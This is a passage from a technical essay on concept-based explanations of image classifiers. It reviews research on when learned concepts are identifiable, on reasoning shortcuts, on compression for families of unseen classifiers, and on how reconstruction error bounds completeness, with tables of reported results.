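They therefore propose two criteria based on how components change the image, not on how their values are distributed. One, "disjoint mechanisms", requires small changes to different components to affect different pixels, as when one component controls a bird's wing and another its head. Each concept in a rotated pair would change both the wing and the head, so the criterion rules out such pairs. The regions can differ from image to image, and the components can have any distribution, including correlated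 Gaussians.

"Independent mechanisms" is a weaker requirement. It lets two components affect the same pixels if the products of their effects at each pixel sum to zero. Recolouring a bar and moving it up can meet this requirement, because moving the bar has opposite effects at its top and bottom edges, so the products cancel. The relative strength of the components' effects must also vary between images. Otherwise, a method could not tell whether to divide a uniform sky into left and right halves or into upper and lower ones.

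Leemann and colleagues confirmed both results on artificial images with known components. When three bars changed shade and a fourth moved, the disjoint criterion recovered the components perfectly, but the independent one failed because all the effects were equally strong. When a single bar changed colour, width and position, the results were reversed.

They then trained a classifier on pictures of simple 3D objects, with floor and background colours correlated to varying degrees. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely each concept matches exactly one component.

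| Method | No correlation | Weakest correlation tested | Strongest correlation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embedding's own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.238 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

Independent component analysis was clearly best when its assumption held, and the disjoint criterion was best when it did not, though no method scored high under correlation. Results were better on the embeddings of variational autoencoders trained on correlated data. There the disjoint criterion scored best in 11 of 12 comparisons and improved on the autoencoder's own axes by up to 29%, but its highest score was only 0.748. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy either criterion exactly.

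None of this involves training a decoder. But the theory does assume that the listed components generate the whole image and that the embedding retains all of them, so in principle the embedding determines the image. In the experiments this was at best approximately true. For example, the researchers extracted 30 concepts from a bird classifier's 512-number embedding. Thirty numbers aren't enough to rebuild a photograph of a bird, but a concept like the one that separated white birds from black ones may still be useful.

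### Comparing groups of data

Extra information about the inputs can also rule out alternatives. Zheng and colleagues use class labels, such as "shark" and "turtle", but no concept labels. In their example, the shark concepts are "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the turtle concepts are "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the classes separates "shell" from all the shark concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle concepts, but not from each other.

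Zheng and colleagues require "structural diversity" to separate every class-related concept. For each concept, some class must have it, and a group of classes must lack it but have all the others between them. Turtles alone can't be that group for "predator", because they also lack "sleek body". Adding a sleek, plant-eating fish would complete the group. If the classes also differ enough in other ways, and the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than necessary, the class-related concepts are unique up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

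Concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, are identifiable only as a block. The method can separate this block from the other concepts, but it cannot separate the concepts within it without more assumptions about how they affect the pixels. The block is therefore similar to a set of remainder variables.

The guarantee can also hold for some concepts when its conditions fail for others. If every dog breed in a dataset is "furry" and "barks", the classes cannot separate those two concepts, but concepts that differ between other classes remain identifiable. In tests on artificial data, learned concepts matched the true ones more closely when the data met the conditions. On photographs of clothing, the learned concepts appeared to control properties such as sleeve length and heel height, although there were no true values to compare them with.

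Zheng and colleagues do assume that the whole input is recoverable. In their basic setting, the class-related and class-independent concepts together generate the input through a one-to-one function. But the individual concepts are unique because of the comparison between classes.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, need much less from the concepts they learn. They too assume that some hidden representation $z$ determines the input and is recoverable from it, but they aim to learn only a few chosen concepts. Each concept is a direction $a$ in the hidden representation, and its value is the product $\langle a,z\rangle$. The data consist of a base dataset and several filtered versions of it, which the researchers call environments. One might contain mostly dark red objects, for example. If the filter favours examples whose concept value is near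 $b$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the density of the filtered data $p_C$ and that of the base data $p$ are related by

$$\log\frac{p_C(z)}{p(z)}=-\frac{(\langle a,z\rangle-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side depends on the input only through the chosen concept. If someone filters the grey circles by size, the ratio depends on $z_1$ alone. In terms of the rotated concepts, the ratio depends on both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so filtering on either alone could not have produced the data. This breaks the rotational symmetry even though the concepts are Gaussian.

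Rajendran and colleagues typically need $n+2$ datasets, including the base, to learn $n$ concepts. The filters must vary enough, and for each pair of concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second. The datasets don't have to be labeled with the concepts they were filtered on. The learned values are then unique up to order, scale and a constant shift. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional hidden representation, about seven datasets are enough, whereas earlier methods that recover the whole representation would need about 1,000.

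They test this by training a network without a decoder to tell filtered examples from base examples. Its last layer has the form of the equation above. On artificial data with four concepts in an eight-dimensional representation, the average correlation between learned and true values was 0.87. Those four concepts could not reconstruct the data, because the other four dimensions were free to vary.

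### What reconstruction does rule out

Reconstruction still narrows the choice. In the earlier example of four drawings of red and blue squares and circles, a concept map could give each drawing two yes-or-no values. Each drawing then has four possible pairs of values, so there are $4^4=256$ such maps. Exact reconstruction requires different drawings to have different pairs of values, which leaves 24 maps. These use three pairs of concepts: shape and colour, shape and match, and colour and match. Each pair accounts for eight maps, because the two concepts can come in either order and yes and no can be swapped for each. Choosing among the three pairs requires some other assumption.

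Labels are one way to constrain the concepts further, but they have a similar weakness. A model can predict the right labels using the wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights but still makes correct decisions as long as both mean "stop".

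They count the shortcuts by checking every assignment of concept values to the true concepts and keeping those that give the right label for all the training data. In their main example, a model receives two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3, the model uses the same concept map for both images, and the head applies the correct rule to the digits it receives. The answer is always right if the concept map preserves every digit's parity, for example by reading 2 as 0 and 3 as 1. It is also always right if the map reverses every parity. Each digit has two possible readings in both cases, so $2^4+2^4=32$ assignments solve the task, but only one of them identifies every digit correctly.

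Bortolotti and colleagues describe a version with digits from 0 to 4, for which they report 63 shortcuts in a table and 64 in the text. But the figures fit the digits 0 to 3 if the two concepts may also swap places, which gives 64 solutions, one of them correct. If the model also learns the head, the count rises to about 111,000. Most of these solutions differ only in how the head treats combinations that the concept map never produces, and about 127 remain once such duplicates are removed.

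A reconstruction penalty discourages the concept map from merging digits. In the hand count, requiring the four digits to stay distinct leaves four assignments that preserve parity and four that reverse it. That requirement removes 24 of the 31 shortcuts. The other seven are one-to-one, such as reading 0 as 2 and 2 as 0, so a decoder can reconstruct the data from them just as well. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a similar case in an addition problem, where swapping two digits satisfies every constraint, and traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints.

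Some tasks avoid shortcuts without a decoder. If the label is the sum itself, two images of 0 must give a sum of 0, so the concept map must assign 0 to both. Pairing a 0 with any other digit then determines the value the map must assign to that digit. More generally, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts of the kind they count, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts and head, up to harmless changes. The proof assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that these determine the label, and that the head does no better when probability is spread over concept values with different labels. It does not assume that the concepts determine the input, so images of the same digit can differ in handwriting.

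### Why the decoder needs style variables

That freedom is a problem for a decoder, which cannot redraw the handwriting from the digit alone. Training could then push slant or thickness into the digit values, the same kind of leakage that reconstruction caused with shape and colour. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore have the encoder produce style variables $s$ alongside the concepts $c$, and penalise

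$$-\mathbb E\big[\log p(x|c,s)\big].$$

Style variables are remainder variables under another name and carry the same risk. If they also record which digit is present, the decoder can redraw the image without using the concepts, and the penalty no longer discourages merging. The guarantee that reconstruction prevents merging therefore assumes that concepts and style are separate. Bortolotti and colleagues take this guarantee from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses the limits of reconstruction as a remedy.

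The experiments compared models on the sum task, which has no shortcuts, and the odd-or-even task, which has many. The table gives F1 scores for the labels and for the concepts.

| Model | Sum, labels | Sum, concepts | Odd or even, labels | Odd or even, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (given the correct rule) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
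| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| SENN (with a decoder) | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

On the odd-or-even task, every model predicted the labels well but learned poor concepts. SENN had the best concept score and hardly merged any digits. Bortolotti and colleagues think its more powerful head is a likelier reason than reconstruction, because adding a reconstruction penalty to the bottleneck model did not improve its concepts. Combining that penalty with two others did not help either. One of these, a contrastive loss that compares altered versions of the same image, reduced merging, but the concepts still did not match the digits.

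The reconstruction penalty's failure is surprising because, when the model learns its own head, Bortolotti and colleagues accept any one-to-one renumbering of the digits that the head compensates for. Keeping all the digits distinct should then be enough to solve the odd-or-even task in the intended way, if training includes every pair of digits. The penalty evidently did not achieve this. Its weight of 0.01 may have been too low, although a loss summed over many pixels can still matter at that weight. The style variables may also have given the decoder what it needed without the concepts.

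## What concepts must retain for classifiers not yet seen

The positions differ first on what "unseen classifiers" means. If it means every possible classifier, the one-to-one proof shows that concepts must recover the input exactly. But this set includes classifiers that accept one arbitrary photograph and reject all others, which few people will ever need to explain. If it means a restricted family, such as classifiers that ignore where in a picture an object appears, the concepts can leave out any information that every classifier in the family ignores.

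In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out how much information such a family needs. They wanted to compress images into as few bits as possible without harming later predictions, even though they did not know in advance what those predictions would be.

### Invariant tasks and maximal invariants

Dubois and colleagues start from changes to the input that should not matter, such as a small shift or a change in brightness. Two inputs $x$ and $x^+$ are equivalent, written $x\sim x^+$, if such changes turn one into the other. A prediction task with label $Y$ is invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same label probabilities:

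$$x\sim x^+\;\Rightarrow\;p(Y|x)=p(Y|x^+)$$

The family consists of all tasks that meet this condition. A maximal invariant is a function $M$ for which

$$M(x)=M(x^+)\;\Leftrightarrow\;x\sim x^+.$$

$M$ gives two inputs the same value exactly when no task in the family is allowed to distinguish them. Dubois and colleagues show that a function of the input keeps the same value under the listed changes if and only if it can be computed from $M$.

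In one version of the drawings, the red or blue square or circle can appear in any of ten places. This gives 40 drawings and $2^{40}$ possible yes-or-no classifiers, more than a trillion. If the family includes only classifiers that ignore place, the pair "shape and colour" is a maximal invariant with four values, so only $2^4=16$ classifiers remain. Concepts for shape and colour are enough to compute all 16, but a decoder could not redraw the pictures from them because they omit place.

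The list of harmless changes needs care because equivalence carries over from one step to the next. If every classifier in the family ignores any rotation of up to five degrees, then none of them can distinguish a 6 from a 9, because 36 such rotations turn one into the other.

### How many bits a family needs

The entropy of a variable, $H$, is the average number of bits needed to record its value. Dubois and colleagues measure the quality of a prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is also in bits. Suppose that predicting from the stored code instead of the input may raise the loss by at most $\delta$ bits on any task in the family. The smallest possible average size of the code is then

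$$\text{Rate}(\delta)=\max\big(0,\;H[M(X)]-\delta\big).$$

The hardest task in the family is predicting $M(X)$ itself, and the proof uses this task to bound what the stored code $Z$ must retain. For any invariant task, the extra loss from using $Z$ is the information that $M(X)$ would add about the label once $Z$ is known. This loss is at most $H[M(X)|Z]$, the remaining uncertainty about $M(X)$, and predicting $M(X)$ reaches that limit. Keeping every task's extra loss to at most $\delta$ therefore requires $H[M(X)|Z]\le\delta$, so the code must carry at least $H[M(X)]-\delta$ bits about $M(X)$. A code achieves this minimum if it stores $M(X)$ for most inputs and a blank for the remaining fraction $\delta/H[M(X)]$, chosen at random.

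Recording everything about the 40 drawings takes $\log_2 40 \approx 5.3$ bits. Ignoring place removes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ of them and leaves 2. A tolerance of one bit would halve that, since a code could then store shape alone. But one bit is the entire uncertainty of a fair yes-or-no question, and a classifier that accepts red drawings would be impossible to predict from that code. Explanations therefore need a tolerance close to zero. At zero, the result also holds for most other measures of loss, including the share of wrong answers.

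Dubois and colleagues illustrate the possible savings with coin flips. Recording $n$ fair flips in order takes $n$ bits. Suppose no later task depends on the order, as with the questions "were more than half of them heads?" and "was the number of heads even?". Two sequences are then equivalent if they have the same number of heads, so the number of heads is a maximal invariant. It has only $n+1$ possible values, so it takes at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. For 1,000 flips that bound is just under 10 bits, and the entropy is about 6 bits because counts near 500 are much more common than the rest. The count is enough to answer any question that doesn't depend on order, but not to recover the sequence or answer a question about the first flip.

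### Two ways to train for a family

Nobody can write down a maximal invariant for photographs, so Dubois and colleagues specify the family by example, using a random alteration $A$ such as cropping or recolouring. They propose two training objectives, both of which use an encoder to turn an altered copy $A(x)$ into a code $Z$ and a learned distribution $q(Z)$ to estimate how many bits the code will take.

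The variational invariant compressor, VIC, has a decoder that tries to rebuild the unaltered input from the altered copy. It minimises the average of

$$-\log q(Z)-\beta\log q(x|Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the reconstruction. This changes what a decoder rewards. An ordinary decoder for the 40 drawings gains most from recording the figure's place. If $A$ moves the figure to a random place before encoding, the place in the altered copy gives no clue to the place in the original, so recording it only wastes bits. Shape and colour still help.

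Bottleneck InfoNCE, or BINCE, never reconstructs anything. It encodes a second altered copy of the same input, giving $Z^+$, along with altered copies of many other inputs. A scoring function $s$ must then pick out $Z^+$ as the match for $Z$. The reconstruction term becomes

$$-\beta\log\frac{e^{s(Z^+,Z)}}{\sum_{Z'}e^{s(Z',Z)}},$$

with the sum running over all the candidates. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, both objectives can reach the optimal rate. A decoder is thus one way to make a code keep what a family needs, but not the only way.

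### What the compression experiments found

The researchers compared their methods with a known optimum on handwritten digits. They replaced each image with another example of the same digit, so the maximal invariant was the label, which takes about 3.3 bits to encode. VIC used 5.7 bits and BINCE used 5.9. With two milder alterations, which also preserved the label but removed less of the other information, VIC used 79.0 and 185.3 bits.

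They then used STL10, a set of small photographs, and altered the test images too so that the invariance assumption held. The table compares each method with lossless PNG files, on which a classifier reached 80.8% accuracy.

| Compressor | Reduction in size | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 3× | 0.7 |
| WebP | 13× | 1.1 |
| Ordinary neural compressor, using its reconstructions | 63× | 21.0 |
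| VIC, using its reconstructions | 269× | 25.1 |
| VIC, using its codes | 175× | 16.1 |
| BINCE | 121× | 0.0 |

BINCE lost no accuracy, while both methods with a neural decoder lost a great deal. Dubois and colleagues attribute those losses to the encoder's architecture, so the table does not isolate the effect of training for reconstruction. It does show that a code can work well for a later classifier without being trained to reconstruct the image.

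Their best-known result was built on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and involved neither objective in full. They noticed that CLIP is trained much as BINCE is, with the caption as the "altered copy" of the image. They froze CLIP, trained a small compressor on its embeddings, and tested the result on eight datasets that the compressor had not seen. An ImageNet photograph took about 1,350 bits, 1,104 times fewer than the 1.49 million it took as a JPEG. A classifier trained on the compressed codes was right 76.3% of the time, against 76.5% with the uncompressed embeddings. CLIP's embedding was already 98 times smaller than the JPEG, and the compressor supplied the remaining factor of 11.

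The saving varied widely and was as low as 7 times for the tiny images of CIFAR-10, mostly because the JPEG files differ in size. Accuracy fell most on images of biological tissue, from 84.5% to 80.9%. Dubois and colleagues also looked for images with different labels but identical codes, and concluded that the codes retained everything these tasks required. That check is weak because, with more than a thousand bits available, almost every image will have its own code.

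The choice of alteration mattered as much as the theory implies. The researchers compared CLIP with SimCLR, a network of the same architecture that learned from cropped, flipped and otherwise altered images instead of captions. CLIP's codes gave 68.0% accuracy at telling car models apart, compared with 29.6% for SimCLR's. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's codes were more accurate, at 78.6% compared with 65.5% for CLIP's. The networks also learned from different data, so the alterations may not explain the whole difference.

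### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Compression Beyond Pixels*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduced CLIP embeddings further, to about 400 bits, and classified images by comparing the decoded embeddings with text, without training a new classifier. Accuracy fell from 90.99% to 83.55% on photographs of pets and from 88.84% to 79.39% on photographs of food. At about 2,000 bits, accuracy was within roughly one percentage point of the original on all four datasets they tabulated. In *Adaptive Transform Coding for Semantic Compression*, Enttsel and Corlay (2026) compared general-purpose codes for the same kind of embedding with a theoretical bound for a code designed for one known task. They interpret the gap as the extra bits needed when the task is unknown.

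*NeuCo-Bench* (Vinge, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that comes closer to the problem of unseen classifiers. Teams had to compress satellite images about 7,000-fold, into 1,024 numbers, without knowing what those numbers would be used to predict. Both winning teams combined several large pre-trained networks. The organisers also tested existing networks by fitting a linear predictor for each task. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average. DINO, MoCo and MAE share an architecture, but DINO and MoCo learned by matching altered views of an image, and MAE by filling in hidden parts. The last column shows the best of three compressors trained to rebuild pixels.

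| Quantity to predict | DINO | MoCo | MAE | Pixel compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.851 | 0.814 | 0.797 | 0.256 |
| Farmland | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.792 | 0.449 |
| Corn and soybean | 0.842 | 0.751 | 0.627 | 0.338 |
| Cloud cover | 0.484 | 0.409 | 0.659 | 0.288 |
| Average biomass | 0.184 | 0.338 | 0.380 | 0.195 |
| Average urban temperature | 0.461 | 0.506 | 0.585 | 0.315 |

Matching views worked better for identifying the kinds of land in an image, while filling in hidden parts worked better for estimating clouds, biomass and temperature. One possible explanation, which Vinge and colleagues did not test, is that the alterations disturbed the brightness and fine detail on which the physical quantities depend. The pixel compressors did poorly on most tasks, but the organisers averaged their output over each image to reach the required size, which may have removed much of the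 information they had kept.

Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, explain why a network trained on matching views may lose even a property that the alterations usually leave alone. In their model, a representation with room for $r$ numbers keeps the $r$ patterns that agree best between two altered copies of the same input. Let $\beta_j$ be the overlap between a yes-or-no task and the $j$-th most stable pattern. The part of the task that survives is

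$$B_r=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\beta_j^2,$$

which is close to 1 if the representation preserves the task and 0 if the task has disappeared. Suppose each altered copy of a drawing keeps its shape but has a 20% chance of switching colour. Between two copies, the correlation is 1 for shape and 0.36 for colour. With room for one number, the representation keeps shape and loses colour completely.

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on 40 attributes of celebrity photographs. In representations of moderate size, preservation came close to 1 for the best-preserved attributes, but the average stayed lower. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the stable patterns, estimated without labels, predicted how well each attribute was preserved, with a median error below 0.05.

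### From compression to concepts

None of these researchers studied concept-based explanations, so applying their results to concepts is an inference, but the main step carries over exactly. A concept map $C$ supports every yes-or-no classifier in a family if and only if inputs with the same concept values are always equivalent. The one-to-one proof still works if groups of equivalent inputs replace single inputs.

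Input recovery and completeness are then the two ends of one scale, and Dubois and colleagues treat both as special cases of their theorem. The 40 drawings show the range between them.

| Classifiers to explain | What the concepts must determine | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One that accepts red squares | That classifier's answer | 0.81 |
| All that ignore place | Shape and colour | 2 |
| All | The whole drawing | 5.32 |

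The first row also shows that the smallest sufficient set may explain nothing. A single concept, "accepted by the classifier", would meet the requirement.

SurroCBM looks better on this reading. If its unseen classifiers depend only on the three digits, the maximal invariant is the number in the image, which has 27 possible values and takes less than 5 bits. A decoder could still help to preserve those bits. Following VIC, one would change the slant and thickness of the writing before encoding the image and train the decoder to reconstruct the original, so that training no longer favored concepts that record slant.

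Choosing a family does not determine the concepts, however, since "shape" and "match" form a maximal invariant just as "shape" and "colour" do.

The number of bits also does not show whether a concept set suits a family of classifiers. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, give an example with a whole number from 0 to 5, where each value is equally likely. Suppose a concept records only whether the number is in the pair 0–1, 2–3 or 4–5. This is enough to answer "at least 2?" and "at least 4?", which together require 1.58 bits. But the concept does not separate 2 from 3, so it is not enough to answer both "at least 2?" and "at least 3?", even though they require only 1.46 bits.

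### Classifiers outside the family

Someone has to choose the family of classifiers before learning the concepts, and that choice reflects how classifiers ought to behave. But an explanation may have to reveal that a classifier behaves differently.

Suppose one clinic prints a stamp in the corner of its X-rays. A hospital's staff decide that no sensible classifier would use the stamp, so they learn concepts that ignore it. The stamp appears on 90% of the X-rays that show a fracture and 10% of those that do not. The hospital then buys a fracture detector that recognises only the stamp. A surrogate model based on the concept "fracture" agrees with this detector on 90% of the images, so the staff conclude that the detector recognises fractures. It would detect no fractures on X-rays from a clinic that doesn't use stamps. The same problem arises when concepts are learned for a family of classifiers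 that ignore watermarks, textures or backgrounds, and the classifiers left out of the family may be the ones that most need explaining.

Compression avoids part of this difficulty. Its invariance condition concerns the correct label, which stays the same when someone brightens a photograph of a dog. The later predictors also receive only the compressed code, so they cannot use the details it leaves out, whereas a black-box classifier receives the original image and can respond to anything in it.

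A badly chosen family causes problems even for compression. *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) warns that invariance is counterproductive when the suppressed variation, such as colour or texture, distinguishes the classes. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded information cannot be recovered if the tasks change. For example, codes that keep only what a caption would mention might not let anyone trace the outlines of objects. The researchers suggest keeping one original copy of the data. Staff could then use it to learn a new set of concepts for a classifier that the existing set does not fit, but they would lose the advantage of a single fixed set.

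Furutanpey and Bunte measured how many more bits a code needs when its scope is widened. They trained one code to preserve 30 broad ImageNet categories and another to preserve 240 narrower ones as well, allowing accuracy to fall by at most three percentage points on the broad categories and five on the narrow ones. On the test images, the first code lost more accuracy than allowed on both sets of categories. The second stayed within both limits but took 35% more bits. Because the first code also missed the limit for the task it was trained on, its narrow scope was probably not its only problem. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, a code trained only to preserve a network's scores for 20 broad classes still supported classification into the 100 narrow ones about as well as a larger code trained to preserve the network's internal features. Information outside the chosen scope can therefore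 survive, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

One could also replace the sharp boundary of a family with probabilities. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, define a distribution over all possible ways of grouping inputs by label. If $G$ records which inputs share a label and $K$ how similar their representations are in a chosen network, the probability of a grouping is proportional to

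$$e^{\operatorname{Tr}(GK)/T}.$$

A low temperature $T$ favours groupings of inputs that the network represents similarly, and a high one makes all groupings almost equally likely. Weighting groupings this way gives an average score over many tasks without training a classifier for each. But if the chosen network ignores the stamp, a grouping by stamp receives little weight at low temperatures, so the average can be good despite complete failure on that task.

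Requiring full input recovery avoids the choice of family in principle, although losing a small stamp adds little to the reconstruction error. Staff who do choose a family can at least test whether a new classifier belongs to it by applying the supposedly harmless changes, such as erasing the stamp, to a sample of images. If any of the classifier's answers change, it is outside the family. If none change, it may still be outside the family because the sample was too small, or the trained concept map may have dropped something that was never on the list of harmless changes.

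## How a small reconstruction error can leave a classifier unexplained

The proof that concepts must recover the input is about exact recovery, but trained models achieve at best a small average error. Concepts that nearly reconstruct the data can explain some classifiers but fail completely to explain others, and we cannot tell which from the size of the error.

### What a small error guarantees

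Kůr and colleagues prove an inequality that connects reconstruction with completeness. Write a network as $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ computes the internal representation and $g$ is the network's own head. As before, $C$ is the concept map, and here the decoder $D$ rebuilds $h(x)$ from the concept values. There are three errors, each a root mean square over the same distribution of inputs:

- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between $h(x)$ and $D(C(x))$.
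- The fidelity error, FE, is the distance between $f(x)$ and $g(D(C(x)))$, the output when the head receives the rebuilt representation.
- The completeness error, MCE, is the distance between $f(x)$ and $\eta(C(x))$ for the best possible head $\eta$.

Unlike Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, the completeness error compares outputs instead of accuracies and allows any head. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the largest factor by which the head can magnify a change in the representation. Then

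$$\text{MCE}\;\le\;\text{FE}\;\le\;L\cdot\text{RE}.$$

The proof takes two steps. The decoder followed by $g$ is itself one of the heads that $\eta$ ranges over, so the best head cannot do worse than it, which gives the first inequality. For the second, the definition of $L$ gives

$$\lVert g(h(x))-g(D(C(x)))\rVert\le L\,\lVert h(x)-D(C(x))\rVert$$

for every input. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root turns this into FE ≤ $L\cdot$RE.

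The argument depends on the network's head only through the value of $L$, so the inequality also holds for any head later trained on the same representation, with that head's own constant. A small reconstruction error therefore limits the completeness error for any unseen classifier that uses this representation and whose outputs do not change too sharply when it changes. This applies, for example, when a hospital adds new heads to one frozen network.

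The bound does not cover a hospital that buys a separate network, because the new network computes a different representation and may use details that the old one discarded. The staff could treat the image as the representation, which would make every classifier a head. But $L$ would then have to cover the entire network, and the usual way to bound it, multiplying the constants of all the layers, can give a very large number. If the inputs vary continuously, a classifier that returns only a label has no finite constant, because its output jumps at the boundary between two classes.

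### Tests on ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues measured how close real errors come to the bound in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They split the network at two points, just before the final layer and one step earlier, and at each point learned 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, including principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder. At both points, the remaining head was simple enough that they could calculate $L$ exactly.

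Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25% to 27% of $L\cdot$RE, and at the earlier point it was 9% to 11%. The method and the number of concepts made little difference. The fidelity error was below $L\cdot$RE partly because $L$ measures the head's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, while the reconstruction errors were spread over many directions that hardly affect the output. At the earlier point, the head also averages the representation over 49 image locations, so some of the errors cancel.

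The fidelity error was substantial, however. With four of the five methods, the score of the class the network chose was off by about 6. Raising one class's score by 6 while the others stay the same multiplies its odds against each of them by about 400. More flexible heads trained on the concept values reduced the overall error by at most about 9%. Most of the error therefore probably comes from information the concepts lack, although a better head might exist.

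They also checked whether the contributions assigned to individual concepts add up to the network's score. With a linear decoder, the contributions add up exactly to the score computed from the rebuilt representation, so their sum differs from the network's score only by the fidelity error. With a nonlinear decoder, the sum can also differ from the score computed from the rebuilt representation. One method defines a concept's contribution as the change in the score when that concept alone is switched on. As the number of concepts rose from 5 to 50, the fidelity error fell, but the sum of these contributions came hardly any closer to the network's score.

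All these measurements concern ResNet-50's own head. A different head could be most sensitive in exactly the directions that the concepts reconstruct worst, and the bound would then be tight.

### 99% of the variance and no information

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variances 99 and 1, respectively. A concept map keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$. The decoder's best guess for $x_2$ is 0, so the mean squared error is 1 out of a total variance of 100, and the single concept retains 99% of the variance.

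Now suppose a classifier accepts an input when $x_2$ is positive. Because $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$, any head that receives only the concept is right exactly half the time.

The inequality holds here, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept explains any of the output. Suppose the representation is the input itself and the head outputs $x_2$. The head's Lipschitz constant and the reconstruction error are both 1, so the bound is 1. The fidelity error is also 1, because the head receives 0 instead of $x_2$, and no other head can do better than always guessing 0. The output's standard deviation is 1 too, so the concept explains none of its variation. The table compares this output with two others.

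| Output | Standard deviation | Completeness error | Bound, $L\cdot$RE | Best accuracy in guessing the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 9.95 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 10 | 1 | 1.41 | 96.8% |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

A bound of about 1 is useful for the first two outputs but not for the third, because it has to be small compared with the spread of the classifier's output. The reconstruction error alone doesn't measure that spread. The share of the output's variance that the concepts fail to explain is at most $(L\cdot\text{RE}/\text{SD})^2$, where SD is the output's standard deviation. For $x_2$, this limit is 100%.

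The stamp on the X-rays can produce the same result. Suppose the stamp covers 100 pixels, changes each from 0 to 1 and appears on a random half of the images, and that the concepts allow a perfect reconstruction of everything else. The decoder's best reconstruction then has a half-strength stamp on every image, which gives an error of 5, however large the X-ray is. A detector that outputs the average of those 100 pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, so the bound is 0.5, which is again the standard deviation of the output.

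The variances also depend on the units. Multiplying $x_2$ by 10 raises its variance to 100, so an autoencoder restricted to one linear concept will keep $x_2$ instead of $x_1$. This rescaling doesn't change the information in the data or the output of any classifier that uses only the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

In this example, a second concept would solve the problem. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the model with the lower reconstruction error is also less useful. The data contain two hidden signals in a large amount of noise. The first signal adds variance along one direction. The second lies along another direction, and rescaling the data leaves this direction with no more variance than pure noise. The two signals are uncorrelated but not independent. In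 one version, the second is positive when the first is far from zero and negative when the first is close to zero.

One experiment compared autoencoders with a single hidden unit on data containing two signals. A linear autoencoder finds the direction with the most variance, so it learns only the first signal. Provably, no nonlinear autoencoder of this form can have a lower reconstruction error, but some also pick up the second signal because they respond to the dependence between the two. When the task was to classify inputs by their position along the second direction, the linear autoencoder's features did no better than chance, while the features of those nonlinear autoencoders did substantially better. Selecting by reconstruction error would therefore have picked the wrong model for this task. The autoencoders were the smallest possible and the data was artificial, so the example shows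 that this can happen, but not how often.

### Pixel variance and image classes

For photographs, the evidence that variance is a poor guide comes mainly from Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They first study a linear model that must do two things with the same $K$ numbers, predict the labels $Y$ and rebuild the images $X$:

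$$\lVert W^\top V^\top X-Y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert Z^\top V^\top X-X\rVert^2$$

Here $V$ is the encoder, $W$ the head and $Z$ the decoder. The best encoder can be derived for every value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ it is the ordinary regression solution, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most pixel variance.

The two tasks do not conflict if the best encoder is the same for every $\lambda$. Their theorem's condition for this can be described with two tables. One records how similar each pair of images is, pixel by pixel, and the other records which pairs share a label. The tasks are compatible only if the $K$ strongest patterns in the first table span the same space as the $K$ strongest in the second. In the 99-to-1 example with $K=1$, the two spaces share no direction.

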